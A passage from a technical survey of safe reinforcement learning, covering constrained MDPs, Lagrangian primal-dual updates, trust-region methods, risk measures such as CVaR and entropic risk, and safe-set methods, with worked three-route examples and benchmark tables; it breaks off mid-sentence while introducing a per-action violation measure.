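The best policy takes the short route one time in six and the middle route otherwise. Always taking the middle route leaves 0.01 of the budget unused. An agent that takes the short route with probability p has an expected cost of 0.10p + 0.04(1 − p), which reaches 0.05 at p = 1/6. Its mean return is then 9.0/6 + 7.68 × 5/6 = 7.90. Randomising helps here only because the short route, which has the higher return, exceeds the budget on its own.

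This example has only one cost constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optima with multiple constraints. At a corner of the linear program's feasible region, the number of positive variables is at most the number of visited states plus the number of cost constraints. Every visited state needs at least one positive variable, so with one cost constraint, at most one state can have a second. On the ten-by-ten grid, some optimal policy therefore randomises between two moves in at most one square and has a fixed move in all the others.

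The usual way to solve an MDP is to work backwards from the end of the episode, picking the best action in each state separately. Efroni and colleagues point out that this may fail in a CMDP. The best action in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in the others. The linear program accounts for this by considering all states together.

A designer may find it hard to defend a robot that, by random draw, accepts a 10% chance of failure on one trip in six. The average failure rate of 5% does not show this difference between trips. If the designer insists on a deterministic policy, the robot takes the middle route and earns 0.22 fewer points per episode, or 2.8% of the return.

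### The price of the budget

A CMDP can also be solved as a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The method uses the Lagrangian, which subtracts a charge for exceeding the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

If a fixed policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and increasing the multiplier λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is within budget, the minimum of L over λ is J_R, reached at λ = 0. Maximising this minimum over policies is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

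The next step is to swap the order, so that the agent maximises for a given λ and we then minimise the result over λ:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; g(\lambda), \qquad g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\bigl[J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)\bigr] + \lambda d.$$

For a given λ, the maximisation is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, the same as with a fixed penalty of w = λ. Swapping the order of the maximisation and the minimisation does not change the result if the CMDP has a solution, because a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. This argument does not apply directly to neural networks, because a network can represent only some policies. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows that a flexible enough network can make the difference between the primal and dual optimal values arbitrarily small.

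In the three-route task, the best route changes at λ = 22 and λ = 42, as it did with a fixed penalty, so g is 9 − 0.05λ for λ below 22, 7.68 + 0.01λ between 22 and 42, and 6 + 0.05λ above 42. It falls until λ = 22 and then rises, so its minimum is 7.90, the same as the answer from the linear program.

The multiplier at the minimum is the extra return per unit of extra permitted cost. Raising d from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the agent take the short route one time in three and increases its mean return by 22 × 0.01 = 0.22, to 8.12. This rate holds only for small changes in d. Once d exceeds 0.10, the multiplier falls to zero because the agent may then always take the short route.

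Even with the right weight, a fixed penalty cannot replace the limit on expected cost. At w = 22, the short and middle routes both score 6.8, so an agent that maximises the penalised reward may take the short route every time and fail at twice the permitted rate. At any other weight, one of the two routes scores higher, so no weight makes the one-in-six mixture the only optimal policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also warn against treating a CMDP as an ordinary MDP with λ held fixed in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. Paternain and colleagues find that varying the penalty weight produces the same trade-offs as varying the safety limit, but that the relationship between the weight and the limit is complicated.

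A limit on expected cost also holds when the reward changes. Raising the reward for arriving by the short route from 10 to 12 made the agent with a fixed penalty go back to that route. With d = 0.05, the best policy after the same change is to take the short route half the time and the long route the other half, for a mean return of 8.4. The agent uses the dangerous short route three times as often as before, but its overall failure rate is still 5%. The Lagrange multiplier on the constraint has risen from 22 to 48.

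### Adjusting the multiplier during learning

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for a linear program. Most practical methods instead update the policy and the multiplier in turn, in what is known as a primal-dual loop:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the expected cost.
2. The algorithm improves the policy for the reward r − λc.
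3. It changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
4. The loop repeats with the new policy and multiplier.

The third step follows from the Lagrangian, whose derivative with respect to λ is d − J_C. Gradient descent therefore raises λ when the policy's expected cost J_C is above the budget d and lowers it when J_C is below d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

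Nothing in this loop checks a policy against the budget before the agent uses it. Suppose the agent in the three-route task takes the best route for the current λ in every round, starting from λ = 0 with η = 90. Each round on the short route raises λ by 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, and each round on the middle route lowers it by 90 × 0.01 = 0.9. The agent spends the first five rounds on the short route, failing at twice the permitted rate, until λ reaches 22.5 and the agent changes to the middle route. One round later, λ is 21.6 and the agent returns to the short route. It then repeats a cycle of one round on the short route and five on the middle.

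Over each cycle, the average cost is exactly 0.05 and the average return is 7.90, the same as for the optimal policy, but the agent never follows the optimal policy in any round. Every sixth round is over budget, and the safety of the final policy depends on when training stops. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, but they have the same problem. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that the Lagrangian method often violates constraints during training because the current value of λ may lead to an unsafe policy.

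Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation using control engineering. The standard update sets λ in proportion to the accumulated excess cost. This is integral control, which responds late and then overshoots. Their PID update adds a proportional term for the current excess and a derivative term for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a newer controller and reports that PID updates still need retuning for each environment.

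Neither the standard nor the PID update was clearly better in the largest recent comparison. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with each update on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs of 35 million steps per setting. The table gives the Point robot's average cost per episode over the last 5% of training.

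| Task | Limit 10, standard | Limit 10, PID | Limit 25, standard | Limit 25, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.61 | 4.10 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 9.06 | 27.47 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 7.78 | 15.56 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 8.88 | 10.68 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

The standard update met the limit of 10 in all four tasks. It exceeded the limit of 25 in three, but by no more than 7%. The PID update exceeded the limit of 10 in three tasks, reaching nearly three times the limit in the goal task, and exceeded the limit of 25 in one. Spoor and colleagues set the derivative term to zero, so they did not test the full method that Stooke and colleagues proposed. Individual runs can also be well above the limit when the average is below it. In the button task, the PID update averaged 24.85 against the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 8.39 across runs.

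### Updates with a built-in limit

Trust-region methods try to keep the expected cost within budget at every update. The best known, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017), approximates return and cost near the current policy as linear functions of the network's weights. It then computes the step that most improves the return while keeping the approximate cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) notes that CPO solves for the constraint analytically during the policy update instead of adapting a multiplier as Lagrangian methods do.

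CPO would stay inside the safe policy set if its approximations were exact. But its linear approximation becomes less accurate as the new policy moves further from the current one, and it estimates the cost from a limited number of episodes. Suppose an algorithm accepts a policy if at most 5 of 100 test episodes end in failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 7% passes this test about 29% of the time. Optimizing for return makes such errors more likely to matter because it pushes the policy towards the edge of the safe set, where even a small error can make it unsafe.

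Feng's 2025 MIT thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, gives this as the root cause of the large violations common in CMDP methods. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when an update is likely to break the constraint. In the best case, it reduced violations by 99% compared with earlier methods at similar task performance. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found that, among older methods, Lagrangian methods were the most effective at keeping costs down. CPO-based methods kept rewards close to those of unconstrained learning but compromised safety, particularly in high-dimensional tasks.

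### Budgets that no policy can meet

A designer can set a budget that no policy meets. Suppose the long route is closed, the agent has to take one of the other two, and the budget d is 0.03. The lowest possible expected cost is then 0.04, so the set of safe policies is empty.

When no policy can meet the budget, a linear-programming solver reports that the problem has no solution, but the primal-dual loop gives no such warning. With η = 90, λ rises by at least 0.9 in every round, and once it passes 22 the agent stays on the middle route. This is the least dangerous policy available, but it still fails a third more often than the designer allowed. The only sign that the budget can't be met is that λ keeps rising while the cost stays the same. Geibel and Wysotzki's search starts with an approximately minimum-risk policy, so it first checks whether the budget can be met.

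A budget that is only just achievable can also destabilise learning, because the multiplier λ may become large. Theorems about multiplier methods usually assume the Slater condition, which holds when some policy meets the budget with room to spare. If the spare room is ξ, episodes last H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal λ is at most H/ξ, as Tran and colleagues note. For episodes of 100 steps, this bound is 10 when ξ is 10 and 1,000 when ξ is 0.1. To reduce this instability, the 2026 paper on ADRC methods divides the objective by 1 + λ. When the budget is impossible and λ grows without limit, the divided objective approaches −J_C, and the agent only minimises cost.

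Budgets become very tight when the designer wants whole episodes to be free of unsafe steps. Paternain and colleagues require a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent stays in a safe region throughout an episode. They limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which is sufficient because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number. For a 95% chance of a safe episode, the budget is 0.05 unsafe steps, compared with the usual Safety Gym limit of 25. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that such a budget may be impossible to meet. In tasks that continue indefinitely, their guarantee covers only a chosen period, because discounting gives later accidents almost no weight.

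### Guarantees about violations during learning

Theorists measure violations during learning in two main ways. One is to add up the amount by which each episode's expected cost differs from the budget, so that cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones. The other is to add up only the excesses:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

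When the agent cycles between the short and middle routes, the first total never exceeds 0.29, however long training lasts, but the second total grows by 0.05 every six rounds and reaches about 50 after 6,000 rounds. An agent can therefore satisfy a guarantee about the first total and still keep exceeding the budget forever.

Efroni and colleagues proved the stronger kind of guarantee for their linear-programming algorithms, in tasks with small, finite sets of states and actions. The sum of excesses grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on this sum is about ten times as large, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. Violations still occur, partly because these algorithms plan with the lowest costs that the data make plausible, which encourages the agent to try actions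 it knows little about. For their multiplier algorithms, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the total with cancellation, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it.

Guarantees that let costs below the limit cancel out violations are still common. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives one for an agent that explores by mixing random actions into its policy. If a share ε of the agent's choices is random and the discount factor is γ, exploration can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ) to an episode's violation, or 2 units of cost when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. For tasks that never end, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) lowers the best known bound on violations over T steps from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3).

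*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the strongest recent result on excesses. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, starts with a stricter budget than the designer's and gradually relaxes it. It also rewards randomness in the policy and penalises large multipliers, which damps the oscillation. The total excess stays nearly constant as the number of episodes grows. However, the bound on this total includes an early phase in which the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode.

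FlexDOME gives up more return than the best methods whose guarantees cover only the average of their policies. Over T episodes, its total shortfall against the best safe policy grows as T^(5/6), compared with √T for those methods. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 100,000 and 1,000. FlexDOME's safety margin shrinks as T^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is still a tenth of its original size.

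Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. FlexDOME kept violations near zero while the ordinary primal-dual method oscillated. But they had multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical margin was too conservative, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested.

A guarantee for the average policy is also of limited use when the designer wants to deploy a single policy. In the three-route cycle, the agent could reproduce the average by storing all its past policies and picking one at random for each episode. Tran and colleagues point out that averaging the weights of the stored networks does not preserve the guarantee. They prove that their algorithm's final policy comes within a chosen tolerance of both the best safe return and the budget. Halving the tolerance takes about 64 times as many episodes, because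 the number needed grows with the inverse sixth power of the tolerance. The best known lower bound grows only by a factor of 4. The guarantee covers only the final policy, and the agent may exceed the budget by more than the tolerance while learning.

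## Limits on rare and severe outcomes

A numerical example illustrates Eckel and colleagues' objection to limits on expected cost. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, and another incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, so any limit on expected cost allows both or excludes both. If cost stands for damage to a robot, the first policy wears the robot down slowly, while the second occasionally wrecks it.

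CVaR and entropic risk can tell the two apart if the designer applies them to the cost instead of the return. The worst episodes are then those with the highest costs, and θ is positive. For the second policy, the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20. Its entropic risk at θ = 0.1 is

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\log\left(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{10}\right) \approx 54.$$

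| Policy | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 5% | Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Costs 100 once in a hundred | 1 | 20 | 54 |

A limit of 5 on either risk measure would exclude the second policy and keep the first. But the entropic risk depends heavily on θ. At θ = 0.01, the second policy's entropic risk is only 1.7, so it would pass.

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by averaging the possible costs with weights that never decrease as the costs get worse. A designer can, for example, put half the weight on the mean and half on the worst 5%, which gives the two policies scores of 1 and 10.5.

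Trained agents can differ in the same way. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) compared several agents on Safety Gymnasium's harder circle task with the Point robot. One agent had a limit on expected cost, and another had a limit on the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. Their mean costs were 4.5 and 5.0, and both exceeded the budget of 25 in about 0.2% of test episodes. In those episodes, the average cost was 300 for the first agent and 26 for the second. The comparison is rough because 0.2% of 5,000 test episodes is only about ten.

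### When the choice of risk measure makes no difference

Suppose that the only possible accident is a single failure, which costs 1 and has probability p. The CVaR of the cost is then p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α. A limit of κ on the CVaR, with κ below 1, therefore allows exactly the policies with

$$p \le \alpha\kappa.$$

This CVaR limit is equivalent to a budget of ακ on expected cost. In the three-route task, a limit of 0.5 on the CVaR of the worst 10% gives the same safe policy set as the budget d = 0.05. An entropic limit also reduces to a cap on p. Switching to a risk measure therefore excludes the policy that takes the short route one time in six only if the chosen limit is equivalent to a smaller budget.

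The choice matters when episodes differ in total cost. They do in Safety Gym, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and an episode can contain from 0 to 1,000 unsafe steps.

The effect of a risk limit also depends on whether the risk measure covers whole episodes or single steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts risk measures in both the objective and the constraints, but applies them to the rewards of individual steps, weighted by how often the policy collects them. This keeps the problem close to an ordinary CMDP. However, if every unsafe step has a cost of 1, such a limit again amounts to a smaller budget, and 300 unsafe steps in one episode count the same as one unsafe step in each of 300 episodes.

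### Why the ordinary Bellman equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The equation works for a limit on expected cost because the penalised reward r − λc adds up over the episode, so the cost already incurred is a constant that does not affect which action is best now.

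With a limit on the tail of the cost distribution, past cost affects the best action. Suppose a robot should not exceed a total cost of 25, and the direct path to its goal crosses a hazard that will add 5. A robot that has incurred 10 can take the direct path, but one that has incurred 24 should go around the hazard. The two robots may have the same position and speed, so a policy that depends only on these can't choose correctly for both.

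Moghimi and Ávila Pires illustrate the problem with an agent that earns 1 each time it stays in a state and 0 when it leaves, which ends the episode. Its return should be as high as possible without exceeding 1. If only the expected return is limited to 1, the best policy without memory stays with probability 1/(1 + γ), which is about one half when the discount factor γ is close to 1. The agent then leaves immediately with a return of 0 in about half of all episodes and exceeds the limit in about a quarter. An agent that keeps track of its total can stay once and then leave, which always gives a return of exactly 1.

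Entropic risk is a partial exception. It uses the exponential of total cost, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so past cost multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. An agent that minimises only entropic risk therefore has its own Bellman equation. But in a constrained problem the agent also maximises expected reward, which past cost does not multiply, so the trade-off between reward and risk changes as cost accumulates during the episode.

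*Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (Ghosh and Moharrami, 2025) gives an example in which an agent earns more reward under a risk constraint if it remembers its path. The constraint requires the entropic value of "utility", a second signal where higher is better, to be at least 1. The agent starts each episode by moving, with equal probability, to a state that gives 1 unit of reward or one that gives 1 unit of utility. Both lead to the same final state, where it chooses 1 more unit of either. An agent with memory picks whichever it has not yet received, so it always ends with 1 of each. An agent without memory must choose with the same probabilities whichever state it came from, so its total utility is uncertain, which lowers the entropic value. At θ = −1, it can choose the reward at most 27% of the time without violating the constraint, so its expected reward is at most 0.77,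 compared with 1 for the agent with memory.

For a long time, no practical method existed for solving risk-sensitive MDPs with constraints. Singh and Kavitha (2022) wrote in *Fixed-point equations solving Risk-sensitive MDP with constraint* that no computationally feasible algorithm solved the finite-horizon version, even for moderate horizons.

### An entropic limit with a running budget

The usual remedy is to add the running total to the state. For CVaR, it relies on a known identity for a random total cost C:

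$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\tau}\left\{\tau + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\tau)\bigr]\right\}.$$

Once τ is fixed, the risk is the expected value of a payoff that depends only on the final total. Ghosh and Moharrami use the corresponding identity for entropic risk. For a total utility G and a negative θ, the entropic value is

$$\max_{\tau}\bigl\{\tau + \mathbb{E}[u(G-\tau)]\bigr\}, \qquad u(t) = \frac{e^{\theta t}-1}{\theta}.$$

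Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best τ is the entropic value itself. The agent starts an episode with a budget of τ and subtracts the utility it receives at each step, which leaves τ − G at the end. It then receives a single payoff of u(G − τ). Because this payoff is a reward on the last step, the Bellman equation holds again for the pair of state and remaining budget.

Before each episode, the algorithm updates its model by estimating the transition probabilities from counts, and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. It then works backwards through the episode to find the best action for every state and budget at the current multiplier λ, chooses τ, and updates λ. Because the budget is continuous, the algorithm rounds it to a grid, which is finer when more episodes are planned. For 15,000 episodes of 9 steps, the grid has about 2,200 levels for each original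 state.

Even with the running budget, some properties of an ordinary CMDP do not hold. The problem is not convex because the algorithm also has to choose τ, so the best value of the Lagrangian dual may differ from that of the constrained problem. λ is then not guaranteed to stay bounded, so Ghosh and Moharrami cap it at K^(1/4), where K is the number of episodes. They also assume that some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget, and leave the conditions for this to future work.

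Ghosh and Moharrami prove that over K episodes, the total shortfall in reward and the total constraint violation each grow at most in proportion to K^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. They believe this is the first result under a risk-sensitive constraint to show both totals growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The bound on the average violation per episode shrinks as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times for the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues. The bound also contains the factor (e^(|θ|H) − 1)/|θ|, where H is the number of steps per episode and a more negative θ means greater aversion to risk. With 9 steps, this factor is 9.4 at θ = −0.01 but about 8,100 at θ = −1, so the guarantee is weakest where the designer is most averse to risk. The bound also lets cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones, and Ghosh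 and Moharrami name a bound without cancellation as future work.

The algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid with two possible moves. One square has the highest reward, 1.5, but the squares around it have little utility and often send the agent in the wrong direction. The table gives results for the average policy over the last 20 of 15,000 episodes.

| Required utility | Reward, θ = −0.0001 | Entropic utility, θ = −0.0001 | Reward, θ = −0.01 | Entropic utility, θ = −0.01 |
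|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| 2.6 | 2.24 | 2.57 | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| 2.9 | 1.88 | 2.80 | 1.92 | 2.78 |

Neither agent reached a utility of 2.9. At the lowest requirement, the agent with θ = −0.01 earned 30% less reward, which Ghosh and Moharrami attribute to the smaller set of policies that satisfy a more risk-averse constraint. But that effect is too small to explain the drop. Total utility on this grid lies between 0 and 3.2, so the entropic value at θ = −0.01 is at most 0.013 below the mean. This makes the two constraints almost identical, and judging by the rewards in the second column, the difference should lower the reward by about 0.02, not 0.85. The more risk-averse agent also ended with far more utility than the constraint required, so the loss probably comes from the learning procedure. Their theorem does not cover these runs, because Ghosh and Moharrami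 used smaller exploration bonuses than it requires.

### Limits that can change after training

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also add a running total to the state, but they use neural networks and give no theoretical guarantee. They build on utility-constrained MDPs, which Kadota and colleagues introduced in 2006. In these problems, the designer can constrain the expected value of any function of the total cost. For Safety Gymnasium, they chose the excess over a budget b:

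$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-b)\bigr] \le 0.$$

The excess of the cost over the budget b is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if the cost never exceeds b. The UCP agent is model-free, but one of its networks predicts the distribution of the remaining cost, and the algorithm computes the expected excess from that distribution. The running total starts at −b and rises with each unit of cost, so the agent always has access to its remaining budget.

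During training, each episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the algorithm keeps a separate multiplier λ for each of 31 starting budgets. The designer can then choose a budget after training. In the easier goal task with the Car robot, a single training procedure gave these results:

| Budget set after training | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 26.2 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
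| Mean cost | 1.5 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 11.0 |

Raising the budget from 5 to 25 adds 11% to the return and multiplies the mean cost by five. With an ordinary CMDP method, a designer would have to train a new agent for each budget to find this out.

The agent does not satisfy its constraint. With a budget of 25, it exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes, and the average cost in those episodes was 31.4. The mean excess across all episodes was therefore about 0.6, far above the algorithm's tolerance of one millionth. Some tolerance is necessary because the excess is never negative, so without it λ could rise but never fall. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires set the tolerance to zero, the return at a budget of 0 dropped from 26.2 to 13.3, and the mean cost fell only from 1.5 to 0.8.

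Agents may also use the budget as an allowance for unsafe behaviour. In the suite's speed-limit tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that agents tended to use up their budget early by moving at unsafe speeds and then switch to safer behaviour. A limit on the total for an episode permits this, although a designer may not want it.

A single total also may not show which kind of accident the agent causes. In the harder goal task with the Car robot, the cost combines entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With a separate budget of 15 for each, UCP had a return of 14.2 and a mean total cost of 12.5. With one budget of 25 for the total, it had a return of 12.5 and a mean total cost of 17.2. When all three separate budgets were set to 0, the return fell to −0.33, but the mean total cost was still 4.3.

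### Whether stricter limits improve performance

Moghimi and Ávila Pires write that stricter, risk-sensitive constraints improved performance in earlier research, even when the benchmark limited only expected cost. They consider their own results consistent with this. The benchmark compares agents on return only if they keep their mean cost below 25.

Experiments with modified versions of UCP allow a direct test because the versions share most of their design. The table shows results for the easier goal task with the Car robot and a budget of 25.

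| Constraint | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, varied budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Expected cost, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Expected cost, one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Expected cost, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

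All five versions met the benchmark's limit, and the three with a limit on expected cost had the highest returns. The stricter constraint made severe episodes much rarer, but it lowered the return by 9% compared with the plain version without a running total.

The pattern is similar in other tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires give the same statistics for twelve tasks: eight with the Point robot and four goal and button tasks with the Car robot. In seven of the twelve, at least one of the versions with an expected-cost limit kept its mean cost below 25. UCP's return was 7% to 58% lower than that of the best of these versions in six tasks, and practically equal in the seventh, the harder circle task. Choosing the best of three versions favours expected-cost limits a little, but the plain version alone met the limit in four tasks and had a higher return than UCP in three of them.

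In the other five tasks, every version with an expected-cost limit exceeded the limit of 25, sometimes by less than 1, while UCP stayed well below it and so wins under the benchmark's rule. UCP's stricter constraint gives it a safety margin for learning errors, but a designer might get a similar margin by slightly lowering the plain version's limit.

Most of UCP's large lead over earlier methods probably comes from parts of the algorithm that have nothing to do with risk. On the easier Car goal task, the plain version of UCP, with an ordinary limit on expected cost, scored 36.7. The best earlier results that Moghimi and Ávila Pires found within the limit were 29.1 for a model-based method and 22.1 for a model-free one. They mention two such parts of UCP, its distributional critics and its use of ten-step returns.

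The claim holds up better for agents trained on varied budgets. In the table, UCP had a better trade-off between return and cost than the corresponding expected-cost version, with 98% of that version's return at 45% of its mean cost.

### Staying in a safe set

Some accidents are so serious that an agent should never cause them, however long it operates. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) shows that keeping an agent in a set of safe states is itself a risk-sensitive problem.

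Take the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy and delete the rows and columns of the unsafe states. In a small example with two safe states, the agent stays in the first with probability 0.9 and moves to the second with probability 0.1. From the second, it returns to the first with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.3 and has an accident with probability 0.2. The restricted matrix is

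$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row adds up to 0.8 because the remaining probability leads out of the safe set. The nth power of the matrix gives the probabilities of moving between safe states in n steps without an accident. In the long run, each further step multiplies these probabilities by Λ, the leading eigenvalue of the matrix. Here Λ is 0.974, so the chance of still being safe falls by about 2.6% per step. An agent that starts in the first state has about an 8% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

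To connect this with entropic risk, let d(i) be the probability that the next state is safe when the agent is in state i. The chance of surviving n steps is the expected product of these probabilities along a path that stays in the safe set:

$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{n-1} d(x_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log d(x_t)\right)\right].$$

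The right-hand side has the exponential form of entropic risk, with log d(x) as the reward for each step. The designer does not have to choose θ, which is always 1 because the exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. Maximising Λ gives the agent the best long-run chance of survival. If Λ is 1, the agent can stay safe forever, but at 0.999 its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about 37%.

Lin and colleagues divide the agent's decision into two parts. An emergency controller maximises Λ, assuming that the regular controller chooses the worst possible action. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities adjusted to describe only runs that stay safe forever. In the two-state example, the probability of moving from the first state to the more dangerous second state is 10%, and the adjustment lowers it to 7.6%. So if Λ is below 1, the regular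 controller plans for an environment safer than the real one.

The agent learns both parts with Q-learning, a model-free method, and also estimates the eigenvalue and its eigenvector from experience. Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's values converge. If some emergency policy can keep the agent safe whatever the regular controller does, an agent following the policy based on the converged values never leaves the safe set. The guarantee does not cover training, when the agent sometimes acts at random, or a policy taken from a finite training run.

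Lin and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with three unsafe squares between the start and the goal. The regular controller picks a direction, and the emergency controller picks either Normal or Shield mode. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 in Normal mode and 0.6 in Shield mode, but Shield mode cancels any move that would enter an unsafe square. The second test used a simplified version of Safety Gymnasium's CarGoal task with a fixed layout, 169 safe states, one unsafe state, and a similar Shield mode.

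After training, the agent's violation probability, averaged over 100 training runs, was exactly zero in both tasks. Lin and colleagues describe the agent's probability of reaching the goal as "substantial". Two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities, even though they could use the same Shield mode. All policies were tested without random exploration and over at most 60 decisions.

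One of the main assumptions in the proofs is that, under every policy, the agent can eventually get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set. The grid satisfies this because a move can slip in any direction, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that CarGoal does not, so their convergence theorem does not apply there. Neither task tests the eigenvalue method where it would be most useful, because in both the designer has supplied a mode that prevents every violation. Λ can therefore reach 1, and the agent only has to learn to use that mode. A harder test would have no perfectly safe action, so the agent would have to compare policies whose values of Λ are all below 1.

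### Estimating rare events

Of the three methods, only Ghosh and Moharrami's learns a model of the environment. A model based on counts can easily miss the rare, severe events that these constraints are meant to limit. If a policy has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 100 in each episode, there is a 37% chance that this cost never occurs in 100 episodes. The model would then estimate the policy's expected cost, CVaR and entropic risk as 0, when the true values are 1, 20 and 54. Ghosh and Moharrami's exploration bonus adds to the danger early in training, much as the optimistic cost estimates of Efroni and colleagues do.

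## Ruling out unsafe actions before learning the task

A limit on cost or risk applies to a whole policy, so an agent has to estimate what a policy will do over an entire episode before it can check the limit. The most direct way to shrink the search is to judge single actions instead. The designer or an algorithm marks each state-action pair as safe or unsafe, and the agent learns the task using only the safe pairs. Its random exploration also stays within those pairs, so the exclusion applies from the first episode. A primal-dual agent, by contrast, may exceed its cost limit for many episodes before its multiplier settles.

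### Counting the policies that remain

A task with 20 states and four actions in each has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. If an algorithm removes one action in every state, 3²⁰ policies remain, about 3.5 billion. The remaining share is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 0.0032,$$

so removing a quarter of the actions removes 99.7% of the policies.

That percentage is a poor guide to safety because it would be the same if the algorithm had removed the safest action in every state. Many policies also differ only in states that the agent never reaches. If a dangerous route in a deterministic task passes through 5 of the 20 states, about 1.1 billion policies follow it, one for each way of choosing actions in the other 15 states. Removing one action in each of those 15 states deletes 98.7% of these policies but makes the agent no safer.

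The number of policies left is also a poor guide to how much reward the agent can earn. Deleting one action in one state leaves 75% of the policies but makes the goal unreachable if that action was the only way there. The maximum reward stays the same even after deleting 99.7% of the policies, if the best policy remains.

In the three-route task, ruling out every action with a failure probability above 5% removes the short route completely, whereas a 5% budget on expected cost still let the agent take it one time in six. But as with Lederer and colleagues' filter, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, because small risks add up over an episode.

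Once the unsafe actions have been ruled out, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. The Bellman equation still holds, and any standard algorithm can search for the best remaining policy.

### A violation measure for each action

In a 2023 master's thesis, *Reinforcement learning by minimizing constraint violation*, Nana proposed a way to score the danger of a single action. Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, describe this violation measure and build their own method on it. The designer lists a set C of constraints and gives each constraint cᵢ a tolerance pᵢ, the highest acceptable probability that one action will violate it. The violation measure of action a in state s is

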